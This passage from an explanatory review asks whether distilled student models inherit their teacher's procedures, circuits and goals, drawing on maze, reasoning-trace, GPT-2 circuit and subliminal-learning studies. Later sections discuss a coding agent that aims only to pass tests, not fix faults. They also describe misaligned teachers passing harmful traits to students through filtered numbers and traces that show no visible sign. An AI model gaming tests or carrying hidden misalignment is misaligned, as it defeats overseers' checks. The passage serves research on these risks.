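At test time the student gets only the maze. It predicts the first snapshot, uses it to predict the second, and continues until it marks its own square as part of the route. Then it makes the marked move. Each step of the outward search only requires marking the open squares next to those already marked, and the student can repeat this as many times as the maze needs.

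The researchers trained students on up to 40 mazes and tested them on 10 new layouts. In 32-by-32 mazes, the moves-only student reached the goal nearly every time in its training mazes but never in the new ones. Procedure cloning succeeded in new mazes up to 100% of the time. A third student had the same information in training, but it predicted the search record only as a side task and did not use those predictions to choose its move. In the large mazes, the side task did not help. The benefit evidently came from computing the move from the steps, not just from seeing them in training.

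The student's mechanism nearly matches the teacher's by construction. The move depends only on the last snapshot, and each snapshot depends only on the one before, so the written search determines the student's move. The experiments did not address how the network computes each snapshot.

The tests also give some evidence about the student's goal. Each maze had its goal in a random place, so a student that had learned to head for one corner would have failed. If the goal had always been in the top right corner, the snapshots would not have shown whether the teacher was searching for the coin or the corner, even as a complete record of its search, because both searches mark the same squares in the same order.

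Procedure cloning is slower than ordinary cloning, and a developer has to decide which parts of the teacher's computation to record. For a set of simple video games, the teacher was a Monte Carlo tree search, which was too complicated to write out in full. Yang and colleagues recorded only the plan it produced, which consisted of a position 15 steps ahead and the moves leading there. When the researchers made the games harder or less predictable, students that predicted this plan before moving did better than students trained only on moves. The search itself did poorly in the less predictable games. The students that predicted plans had learned to do so without running the search, so better performance from training on written steps doesn't by itself mean that a student has learned the teacher's procedure.

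In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) translated the internal states of a hand-coded solver for a grid-based game into short sentences, such as "open red door to explore". An agent trained to produce these thoughts and act on them learned faster than one trained on actions alone, and its advantage grew as the tasks became less like the training tasks. When they gave the agent the solver's thoughts in place of its own, it succeeded at almost every task, so the thoughts did guide its actions.

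An early version of the agent trained only on correct thoughts. When it made a mistake at test time, it switched back and forth between wrong plans and never tried a new one. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training. DAgger was designed to solve the same problem of accumulating errors. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that this problem also affects language models trained on long traces.

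### When the steps are prose

The snapshots of a breadth-first search show all of the program's working, but a language model teacher may reach its answer in a way that its written steps do not describe. The student in the maze had to read its move from the last snapshot, whereas a student language model can look back at the question when it writes its answer. It could therefore work out the answer directly from the question and write steps that do not affect the answer.

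Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, looked for evidence that students learn when to think hard, and not only how to write at length. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The students were six smaller models trained on its written reasoning. The researchers compared each student with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size that had not been trained on that reasoning.

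The researchers gave every model problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement for which earlier studies had measured people's reaction times. They then calculated how closely the length of a model's reasoning followed these times, using the logarithm of both.

| Models | Correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
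| Six comparison models | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students were more accurate than the comparison models, but the length of their reasoning was less closely related to how hard people found each problem. They wrote about as much as the teacher overall, but they didn't write the most on the same problems. The correlation between their reasoning length and the teacher's was 0.32, against 0.39 for the comparison models, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

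Hu and colleagues found that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per unit of accuracy as the comparison models. They conclude that distillation makes students lengthen their answers by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is. But multiplying every length by 2.44 just adds 0.89 to its natural logarithm, which leaves the correlation with human times unchanged. Since that correlation differs substantially, the students must also vary their answer lengths differently across problems.

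Their explanation is that supervised training gives every token in a trace the same weight. Reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher for reaching correct answers, which preserved long reasoning where it helped. The student trains only on the finished text. If 20 tokens in a trace of 1,000 determine the direction of the argument, they make up 2% of the terms in the loss, and the other 980 tokens may be filler.

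Tokens with equal weight in the loss can still have unequal effects on the student. Training raises the logit of each recorded token in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the student already gives it. A decisive step with a probability of 0.1 therefore has 90 times the effect of a filler word with a probability of 0.99. But an unfamiliar mannerism can be just as improbable as a decisive step, so the student can learn the teacher's verbal habits just as strongly.

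The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. The teacher is much larger than any of the students, and the study included no small model that had learned to reason from rewards. At least one student was also compared with a model other than the one it was built from. DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter student from the raw version of Qwen2.5-Math, but Hu and colleagues compared it with the instruction-tuned version. The student's lower correlation therefore need not mean that distillation destroyed an ability it once had.

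Researchers disagree about what the length of a reasoning trace measures. Vankov and colleagues argued that it may reflect a show of reasoning more than real computation, while de Varda and colleagues found that, in models trained by reinforcement learning, it tracks established measures of difficulty. Hu and colleagues think each side is right about a different kind of model, because length is informative in the teacher but much less so in the students. Even if they are right, similar effort would be only indirect evidence of a similar procedure, since the same problems can be hard for two different methods.

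### Tracing a student's sentences to their source

A student might reproduce the teacher's reasoning on familiar questions but revert to its earlier behavior on new ones. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to check this in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*. They gave distilled students questions from a mathematics competition and a graduate-level science test, then split the answers into sentences. They ran the same text through the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled student, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each sentence. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long sentences wouldn't score lower just because of their length.

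The researchers sorted the sentences by comparing the three probabilities. These invented examples use thresholds within the range they chose:

| Teacher | Student before distillation | Student after | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Teacher sentence |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Student sentence |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Boosted sentence |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Shared sentence |

A boosted sentence is one that the teacher and the original student found about equally likely, but that distillation made more likely.

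Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average, so the students did not just revert to their old habits. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the student was analysing the question and planning its answer. They were also more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. In the smaller students, boosted sentences were more common in incorrect answers, so some of the existing habits that distillation strengthened were apparently not useful.

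To test the method, Liu and colleagues analyzed a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces as if its teacher had been OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Teacher sentences then made up the smallest category, so the labels reflect something specific to the real teacher and not just a general style of reasoning. The labels can still mislead, as they did for one student whose output was labeled almost entirely as teacher sentences after about 4,000 tokens. The original model could not handle texts much longer than that, so by then it would probably have assigned a low probability to any sensible sentence.

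Because of the link with correct answers, the researchers then trained students on the response with the most teacher sentences when a question had several teacher responses. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than with responses chosen at random. In the one setting where they also tried choosing the longest response, accuracy was 58.7% with their method, 57.9% with the longest response and 56.2% with random choice. Most of the gain in that setting could have come from having more text to learn from.

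These results are good evidence that the student's behaviour matches the teacher's, even on new questions. They are weaker evidence about mechanism, because two models can assign the same sentence a high probability for different reasons. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) examined mechanism a little more directly by looking at attention. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences in a trace, often ones that set a plan or express doubt. The researchers identified these heads in a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, ran both models on 128 of the teacher's traces, and ranked the sentences by how much attention they received through those heads.

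After distillation, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on a broader set of academic questions. The overlap between the models' top five sentences grew by roughly half a sentence. Hartman and colleagues interpret this as the student inheriting the teacher's key sentences, but most of the agreement between the rankings existed before the student had seen any traces. Almost any language model may attend to sentences that set a plan. Training a student on another model's traces would have shown whether the small increase depended on this teacher. Attention also only indicates which text a model reads, and the researchers did not alter it to see whether the answer changed.

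### Can the student continue the reasoning?

If a student can follow the teacher's method, it should be able to take over partway through. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and checked whether they could finish it. For each of 1,000 solutions, they sampled four continuations per student from each starting point. A developer can run this test before distillation to find out whether a student can use the teacher's steps.

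A student with 0.6 billion parameters finished correctly 71.0% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85.5%, and one with 4 billion 91.9%. Li and colleagues had divided the solutions into 500 "robust" ones that the smallest student was likely to get right and 500 "fragile" ones, of similar length, that it was unlikely to get right. The smallest student finished correctly in 94.0% of attempts on robust solutions and 48.0% on fragile ones. For the 4-billion-parameter student, the figures were 99.1% and 84.8%. Some narrowing of the gap was expected because the researchers had chosen the fragile solutions based on the smallest student's weaknesses.

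For the smallest student, the gap between robust and fragile solutions fell from 65.7 points with a quarter of the solution revealed to 23.4 points with three quarters revealed. That student could often do the last part of a calculation even when it couldn't reach that part by itself.

Soft targets seem to help, especially with fragile solutions. On one set of hard problems, training on fragile solutions with a reverse KL loss, KL(q ‖ p), gave accuracy 15.8 points higher than training on the recorded tokens. With robust solutions, the advantage was 8.8 points.

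Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures success but doesn't show how a model represents its reasoning. A student that finishes a solution may be following the teacher's method, or it may have switched to its own after the hard part. One could distinguish these by giving the student a half-finished solution that uses an unusual but valid method and checking which method it continues with.

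### A coding agent and its teacher

Agents' procedures are easier to compare because their runs record actions as well as words. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents on a benchmark of real software bugs. One agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had been trained on runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale reduced each run to a sequence of actions, such as searching the code, reading a file, editing it or running a test, and combined frequently recurring sequences into longer procedures.

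The analysis compared the procedures in 284 of the teacher's runs and 498 of the student's. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.25, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. This was the lowest divergence of any pair. The average was 0.52 for models from different generations of the same family and 0.53 for the same model running in two different software frameworks.

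Creating a file and then running a test was the pair of actions that most distinguished both the teacher and the student from other agents. The student was more repetitive than the teacher, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower.

The student's behavioural habits resemble the teacher's so closely that shared software is unlikely to explain the similarity. Both models ran in the same framework, but so did several of the less similar pairs. Without runs from Qwen2.5-32B, the model the student was built from, we can't tell how far distillation moved the student towards its teacher.

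Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed. The evidence is thin, because successful runs shared only slightly more of the teacher's patterns of tool use than failed runs did (0.204 versus 0.193). Easier faults might also explain the difference, by producing both more success and more typical behaviour.

These figures also provide little evidence about the student's goal. Every task asked the agents to repair a fault, so an agent that aimed to fix the software and one that aimed only to pass the tests could have acted the same way throughout.

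### Reasoning written with the answer in view

A trace can be useful for training even when it plainly doesn't record how the teacher found the answer. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained students to predict the products of chemical reactions. They gave the teacher, Kimi K3, the correct products of 40,000 reactions and asked it to write reasoning that led to each one. An 8-billion-parameter student predicted 1.2% of products correctly before training, 31.0% after training on these traces, and 42.8% after further training on its own output.

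Without being shown the product, the teacher predicted it correctly only 57.4% of the time. It did especially badly on reactions whose descriptions left out a necessary reagent, usually concluding that nothing would happen. When shown the product, it could explain the same kinds of reaction well. The student learned from these explanations and outperformed the teacher by a wide margin on three such classes of reaction. It cannot have inherited the teacher's method of finding those products, because the teacher usually didn't find them without being shown.

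Training on the traces also changed how the student reasoned. Before training, all of the student's traces contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After training, 13% did, close to the teacher's 11%. Aneesh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the teacher's directness: they had asked for concise reasoning in a fixed format, and the teacher already had the answer it needed to reach. A writer who knows the answer has little reason to record false starts or check the result.

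Prompting did not restore useful checking. When the researchers asked the student to consider alternatives, it used such phrases about 2.4 times as often but became no more accurate. It also gave up correct answers too easily. Telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points after distillation and by 9.2 points after the final stage of training. Most of the increase in this loss came after training had stopped using the teacher's traces, so the traces cannot be the only cause.

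Most reasoning traces come before the answer, which makes any gap between the written reasoning and the model's computation harder to see. Oderinwale found signs of such a gap in Claude 3.7 Sonnet by comparing the actions it mentioned in its reasoning with the actions it took. The precision of its descriptions was 0.625, and shuffling the reasoning between runs only lowered it to 0.623. The scores are close partly because most repairs involve the same few kinds of action, so almost any description would fit. Even so, a student trained on such runs gets little evidence that the reasoning should determine the actions.

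Written steps can therefore teach a student a new procedure, which it can carry out in writing. In the maze, the teacher used the same procedure. With language models, the student may instead learn a method that the teacher described but never used, or learn to write the description while reaching its answers some other way. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes, or comparing the two models' internal features and circuits.

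The teacher's written steps also often omit its reasons for stopping. A breadth-first search stops when it finds the goal, and its snapshots show this. DeepSeek-R1 learned when to stop from many attempts that ended too early or went on too long, but its students were trained only on finished traces. They had to learn when to stop without those attempts, which may be why their effort matched problem difficulty so poorly.

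A goal can be just as hard to infer from the text. Suppose a coding agent ends every repair by writing that the tests pass and the work is done. If the tests were sound in every recorded case, those words fit both an agent that aims to fix faults and one that aims to pass tests. A trace that names the goal is more informative, but a student could learn to write "I am heading for the coin" and still go to the corner. A researcher could test whether the stated goal affects the student's actions by changing "coin" to "key" in its trace and seeing whether the student goes to the key. Hu and Clune did something similar when they replaced their agent's thoughts with the solver's. None of the studies of language-model students changed the goal stated in a trace.

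## Comparing the internal workings of teachers and students

When the teacher is itself a neural network, researchers can compare its internal workings with the student's. Researchers who studied Leela's look-ahead circuits could not do this, because Leela's teacher was a search program, which has no attention heads. Output agreement is a sensible first test, since a student that had copied its teacher's internal procedure would give the same outputs, including the same mistakes. Students match their teachers' outputs less closely than the word "distillation" suggests.

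### Agreement with the teacher, and where it comes from

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students often made very different predictions from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. Until then, the usual account was that soft targets let a student copy its teacher closely. The researchers traced much of the mismatch to optimisation, since training could fail to match the teacher even on the training images. Adding synthetic images to one training set raised fidelity, meaning how well the student's predictions match the teacher's, but lowered test accuracy, so the most accurate student is not necessarily the most faithful. In language models, distillation brings a student's responses closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning does, but that closeness correlates only weakly with how well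 the student performs, according to *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

Two networks that learn from the same labelled images will agree on most new images even if neither copies the other, so raw agreement is hard to interpret. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, measured how much agreement distillation adds, using more than 4,000 trained models. In their main experiments, the student had the teacher's architecture and starting weights, so a perfect copy was possible. They compared the student with two controls. One started from the same weights but trained on the labels alone, with the examples in a different order. The other was trained like the student, but with a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability and so conveyed no information.

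On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the independent network disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images. The student disagreed on 15.1%, even though matching the teacher made up 90% of its loss. The teacher's close fit to its training images helps explain why distillation had so little effect. The teacher's average loss on those images was 0.0014, equivalent to a probability of 99.9% for the correct label, so its soft targets were almost identical to the labels the independent network already had.

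The researchers then trained new teachers on randomly altered images, which left them much less certain about their training data. This time the independent network disagreed with the teacher on 19.6% of test images, while the student disagreed with it on 13.6%. Distillation had transferred something from the teacher, but that transfer did not explain the best accuracy, because a control with the uninformative teacher got 65.7% of the images right and no distilled student averaged more than 64.4%. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation often helps by discouraging overconfidence, regardless of what the teacher has learned.

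Where distillation did increase the student's agreement with its teacher, the increase was largest on the teacher's mistakes. With the less certain teachers, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong but, judging from the overall figures, by only about 3 points on images it got right. The researchers found the same imbalance in audio and language models, and warn that distillation may amplify a teacher's errors.

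Part of the imbalance is unavoidable. If an independent network already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the images the teacher gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, agreement can rise by at most 5 points in the first group and 50 in the second. The result therefore doesn't show that students copy errors more readily than correct answers. But shared errors are better evidence of copying, because both models could have learned the correct answers from the labels. Students also copied an error that researchers had built into a teacher.

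This evidence concerns how closely a student's behaviour matches its teacher's, but it suggests that a student may fall well short of reproducing its teacher's internal procedure simply because it has not fully learned the teacher's outputs.

### Which features of the input the student relies on

A student could agree with its teacher on every training example while relying on different features of the input, as a corner-seeking network does in the maze. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a group that included Krueger, turned this possibility into a test. They describe each example by a list of underlying attributes z, which a process g turns into an input such as an image. A model f uses the mechanism I, a subset of those attributes, if

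f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) whenever z′ and z have the same values for I

In the maze, the attributes might be the wall layout, the player's position, the coin's position and the floor colour. A network uses the walls, player and coin if changing the floor colour never changes its move. Two models share a mechanism in this sense if they ignore the same changes. The definition depends only on outputs, so a lookup table and a search program could share a mechanism. Applying it is more like testing the models by moving the coin than like comparing their circuits.

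One of their tasks uses strings of bits divided into groups. A selector picks out one group, and the label is "odd" or "even" depending on the number of 1s in that group. The string also contains two extra bits, which can reveal the label. In a simplified example, the groups are 110, 100 and 011, and the selector points to the middle one. It contains a single 1, so the label is "odd". The extra bits are 1 and 0, so they also contain a single 1. A model that counted only the 1s in the extra bits would get the right label with much less computation.

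The teacher learned from strings in which the extra bits were no help, so it had to use the selected group. Students then learned from the teacher's outputs on strings where the extra bits revealed the answer with varying frequency, and were tested on strings where those bits were random. They learned the teacher's rule more slowly as the shortcut became more common, and never learned it when every training example contained the shortcut.

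This is a controlled version of the coin and corner example. The student learned the easier rule even though it had the teacher's full probabilities, which also agrees with the earlier calculation in bits.

In a second task, each image combined a photograph, a picture of clothing and a scrambled patch whose position could reveal the label. When the patch was informative for both teacher and student, both learned to use it and largely ignored the pictures. A student could also learn to use the clothing picture even though its teacher never had. The teacher labelled the images correctly using the patch, and the clothing picture also predicted those labels.

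Wu and colleagues tried two ways of making students more faithful to their teachers. In Jacobian matching, the student also learns how the teacher's output would respond to tiny changes in each part of the input. Students trained this way learned the harder rule faster, provided some examples lacked the shortcut. Contrastive distillation, which aligns the two models' internal representations just before the output, matched the teacher's probabilities most closely but could lower accuracy by about 40%. The researchers caution that these effects depend on the dataset.

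Students can also share more with a teacher than their accuracy suggests. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha et al., 2022) found that students inherit some of a teacher's invariances and weaknesses. One experiment compared students with the same network trained without a teacher, using students selected so that both were about 70% accurate. Images altered just enough to fool the teacher fooled the students more often than they fooled the independently trained network.

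These two findings are compatible. Distillation passes on some incidental properties of the teacher, but a student can still fail to learn the teacher's rule if an easier one also fits the data.

### A number sequence in GPT-2 and its student

The most detailed comparisons of circuits use GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its student DistilGPT-2. The teacher has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and the student has 6 layers and 82 million. Each layer in both models contains 12 attention heads and an MLP, which processes the information at each position separately.

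Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied how the two models continue a sequence of numbers hidden among other words, such as:

*Van done in 1. Hat done in 2. Ring done in 3. Desk done in 4. Oak done in*

The next word should be "5". The researchers measured performance by subtracting the logit of the last number in the list, here "4", from the logit of the correct number. The average difference was 6.11 for the teacher, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the last number in the list, and 3.75 for the student, which makes it about 43 times as likely.

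To find the circuit, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with averages from scrambled prompts and recorded how much performance fell. They worked out each head's job from the words it attended to, then checked the main ones by restoring intact activations and by training probes. The layers and heads in this table count from zero:

| Job | Teacher's head | Student's head | Teacher's performance lost without it | Student's performance lost without it |
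|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking repeated words and earlier numbers | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% | – |
| Detecting the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

The student follows much the same sequence of steps as the teacher, but it depends more heavily on each one. A single MLP in the student also appears to do the work of the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10. The student has no counterpart to the teacher's layer 8 MLP, which pushed the answer towards repeating "4" and made performance slightly worse.

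Haskins and Adams found similar concentration in two other pairs. Removing a component reduced performance by 6.3% on average in Google's BERT and by 16.9% in its student DistilBERT. The figures were 0.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.2% for a student with half as many layers. Haskins and Adams attribute the difference to the students' smaller size, which leaves less room for backups. The study did not include a small model trained without a teacher, which might be just as fragile.

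### Copied outputs or copied weights?

The resemblance in the table may also come from the student's starting weights. Hugging Face, which made DistilGPT-2, started it from every other layer of GPT-2 rather than from random weights. The model card for *DistilGPT2* describes a procedure similar to the one for DistilBERT. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that DistilBERT began with its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

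If DistilGPT-2 used the same six layers, its layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9. The table pairs the same layers, and the head numbers also match. The teacher's head with no counterpart was in layer 1 and the missing MLP was in layer 8, and the student would have received neither layer. Much of what looks like a procedure learned from the teacher's outputs may therefore be copied weights that further training left in place. The merged MLP is harder to explain this way, because a copy of layer 9's MLP should resemble the original most, but the student's was slightly more similar to layer 10's.

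DistilGPT-2 started from GPT-2's weights, so the two are more alike than a student and teacher would normally be. But the student's smaller depth makes them less alike. It has six layers and 72 heads, compared with GPT-2's twelve layers and 144 heads, so computations that must happen in sequence across layers have only six layers to run in. A useful control would be a six-layer model that starts from GPT-2's layers and then trains on ordinary text without a teacher. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues built such models, and the best of them predicted new text about as well as DistilGPT-2. Comparing that model's circuits with DistilGPT-2's would show how much the teacher's outputs contributed.

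### One circuit lost and one kept

In *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the same two models on tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 earlier researchers had already mapped. The first is to complete sentences such as:

*Mary and John went to the park. John gave a ball to*

The answer is "Mary". In GPT-2, some early heads detect that "John" appears twice. Later heads, called S-inhibition heads, then steer attention away from "John". Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

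GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time, while DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On average, the student gave the repeated name about 1.6 times the probability of the correct one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour names it has seen more often, though they did not test this. They also searched the student for heads that might replace the name-mover heads. Some candidates had attention patterns that correlated with the teacher's at up to 0.78, but none attended selectively to the correct name.

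The other task is to continue a sentence with a plausible year:

*The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*

When a prompt gives a starting year ending in 32 and asks for the last two digits of a later year in the same century, any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. In GPT-2, early attention heads carry information about the starting year, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to favour later years. GPT-2 gave valid continuations a total probability of 0.855, and its student, DistilGPT-2, gave them 0.750, or 87.7% as much. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as the teacher's main comparison head in layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945.

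The student may have had this head from the start, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe it as having remapped the comparison into an earlier layer. The head is head 1 of layer 9 in the teacher and head 1 of layer 4 in the student, the same pair Haskins and Adams found in the number task. If the student's layer 4 started as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, training only had to preserve the head. The correlation also shows only where a head attends, not what it does with the information. On ordinary stories, the attention patterns of matched heads throughout the two models already had an average cosine similarity of 0.894.

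The causal evidence is better for the early heads. The researchers ran each model on altered prompts and restored the original activations of one head at a time. Restoring two early heads recovered 52% and 47% of the lost probability in the student, compared with 61% and 56% in the teacher. One of them, layer 1, head 5, has a similar function in both models. Copying cannot explain this, because the student's layer 1 would have started as a copy of the teacher's layer 2. Distillation may have rebuilt the function, but Haskins and Adams found no counterpart to the teacher's head when they studied number sequences. As Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge, nobody has traced the student's whole path from the starting year to the answer, so the evidence supports only a partial match between the two models' mechanisms.

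They propose that a circuit survives if its steps fit within the student's depth. The copied layers suggest why the teacher's circuit for names may not have fit. On the same assumption about which layers the student received, it began with 15 of the circuit's 26 heads, including three of the five name-mover heads. In the teacher, induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, come mostly before the S-inhibition heads that use their output. The copied heads of both kinds came from layer 7, so they would be in the same layer of the student, where neither could use the other's output. The student may therefore have started with many of the circuit's parts but not in a working order. Two circuits in one pair of models are too few to establish the rule.

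The lost circuit is also not a case of the same behaviour produced by different means, because the student cannot do the task. That creates a problem for attempts to summarise similarity in one number. Haskins and Adams match each teacher component with the most similar one in the student and average

S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

over all the pairs, where S is the similarity of the two components' activations and I_T and I_S are their importance to the task in each model, from 0 to 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.92 on the names task, even though only one of them can do it. A pair that matters in neither model contributes its full similarity, so a large number of irrelevant components can hide the loss of a few essential ones.

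### Features of distilled reasoning models

Tracing a full circuit is much harder in larger models, so some researchers compare features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a step in which the model checks its work. Baek and Tegmark (2025) used sparse crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features from the activations of more than one model. Haskins and Adams report that Baek and Tegmark found that distillation reshapes the features of language models and leads to specialised reasoning mechanisms. Faumi and Sumanathilaka add that the distilled models had feature directions of their own.

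This suggests that training on reasoning traces changes more than a student's writing style. It is weaker evidence that the student reasons like its teacher, because a new feature for checking work could drive the student's answers in a way that has no equivalent in the teacher.

### Adding the teacher's components to the loss

If training on the teacher's outputs doesn't determine which procedure the student learns, a developer with access to the teacher's activations can train the student on those as well. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (*Circuit Distillation*, 2025) tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In one task, which required keeping track of objects, the model is told that the keys are in box C and the phone is in box A, and has to say what box C contains.

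The method has three steps:

1. Identify the attention heads that perform the task in the teacher, using earlier research on its circuit.
2. Switch off heads one at a time in both models, and match each relevant student head to the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect.
3. Train the student to give the teacher's answers while making each matched pair of heads represent the inputs in similar ways.

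The combined loss is

L = L_answers + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the matched pairs and λ sets the weight of the added term. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures whether two components treat the same inputs as similar to each other. It runs from 0 to 1 and works even when the components differ in size.

The 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy was 72% before training. Training on answers alone raised it to 77% or 78%, depending on whether the researchers updated only the circuit's heads or the whole network. The added loss raised it to 82%, close to the teacher's 85%. Matching whole layers instead of individual heads gave 79%, and matching heads at random reduced accuracy to 63%. The added loss helped less on a second task, which asked where a character in a story falsely believes an object is. Training on answers alone gave 62% or 63%, and the added loss gave 65%, well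 below the teacher's 76%.

The researchers then looked inside the smaller student on new object-tracking prompts:

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of matched heads (CKA) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the correct object in key heads | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between matched heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

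The rise in CKA to 0.71 is unsurprising, because the loss rewarded it directly. The other two rows are more informative, because both measures moved closer to the teacher's even though the added loss included no target for which object the heads should attend to or how much each head should affect the answer.

The middle column is the most relevant to ordinary distillation. Training on answers raised this student's accuracy from 68% to at least 73% but barely brought its heads closer to the teacher's, so the student improved mostly in some other way. This is direct evidence that a student can come to behave more like its teacher without its internal workings becoming much more similar, even when both models are from the same family. A developer who distils a rival's model through its written answers cannot add the term this training leaves out, because it requires the teacher's activations.

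Even with that access, the method works only if somebody already knows the teacher's circuit and the student has a weak version of the ability, since otherwise there would be nothing to match. A correlation of 0.55 also means that the two models still differ considerably.

### From number sequences to goals

The circuit studies provide evidence on whether teacher and student use the same mechanism for particular skills, but they don't test whether the two share a goal. The correct name or year is the same whatever a model is trying to achieve, and a model could use the skill of completing it in pursuit of any objective. Wu and colleagues' experiment with strings of bits comes closer to testing for a shared goal because the teacher's rule and the shortcut can be made to disagree, although a rule for labelling strings is still not a goal.

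The results suggest that a student might lose the parts of a teacher that keep it pursuing the right goal. Haskins and Adams think a student may save capacity by dropping a component that does little for most tasks. Suppose a coding teacher has a circuit that checks whether a test is valid before relying on it. If nearly all the tests in the training data are valid, the circuit hardly affects the recorded actions, and a student could drop it with almost no increase in loss. A student that starts from the teacher's own layers might keep the circuit because nothing removes it, while one that starts from other weights would have to learn it from the few cases where it mattered. Starting weights also affect whether traits pass from one language model to another.

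## Experiments that plant a trait or hide a capability in the teacher

DistilGPT-2 may resemble GPT-2 largely because it started from GPT-2's layers, which makes it hard to tell what the teacher's outputs contributed. A cleaner test is to give the teacher a known trait, remove every visible sign of it from the training data, and see whether the student still acquires it. Researchers have also suppressed an ability in the teacher and checked whether the student has it in a hidden form. The results seem to conflict, but the students' starting weights explain much of the difference. A student can pick up its teacher's liking for owls from lists of numbers, yet when a teacher's Korean has been suppressed, its student can be almost as slow to learn Korean as a model that never saw any.

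### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, to tell a language model to love owls. They had it continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384, and discarded every answer that broke a strict number format. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the prompt, on the remaining lists. This student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before fine-tuning. The method also transferred preferences for other animals and for trees.

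Fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which model generated them, so the researchers trained a control student on numbers from the original model without a system prompt. The later version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on code written by the teacher had a similar effect.

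Cloud and colleagues also used broadly misaligned teachers, which gave harmful answers to many kinds of question. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from one teacher's lists, but its student still gave harmful answers. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data, and the researchers found no sign of them when they checked by hand.

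The owl prompt must have changed which numbers the teacher wrote, because otherwise the student and the control would have had statistically identical data. Suppose there are 10,000 lists of 10 numbers, and the prompt raises the probability of a particular number from 10% to 12% at 1 position in 20. Each of those positions provides only 0.003 bits of evidence on average that the teacher had the prompt. But the 5,000 positions together provide about 15 bits, or odds of more than 30,000 to 1.

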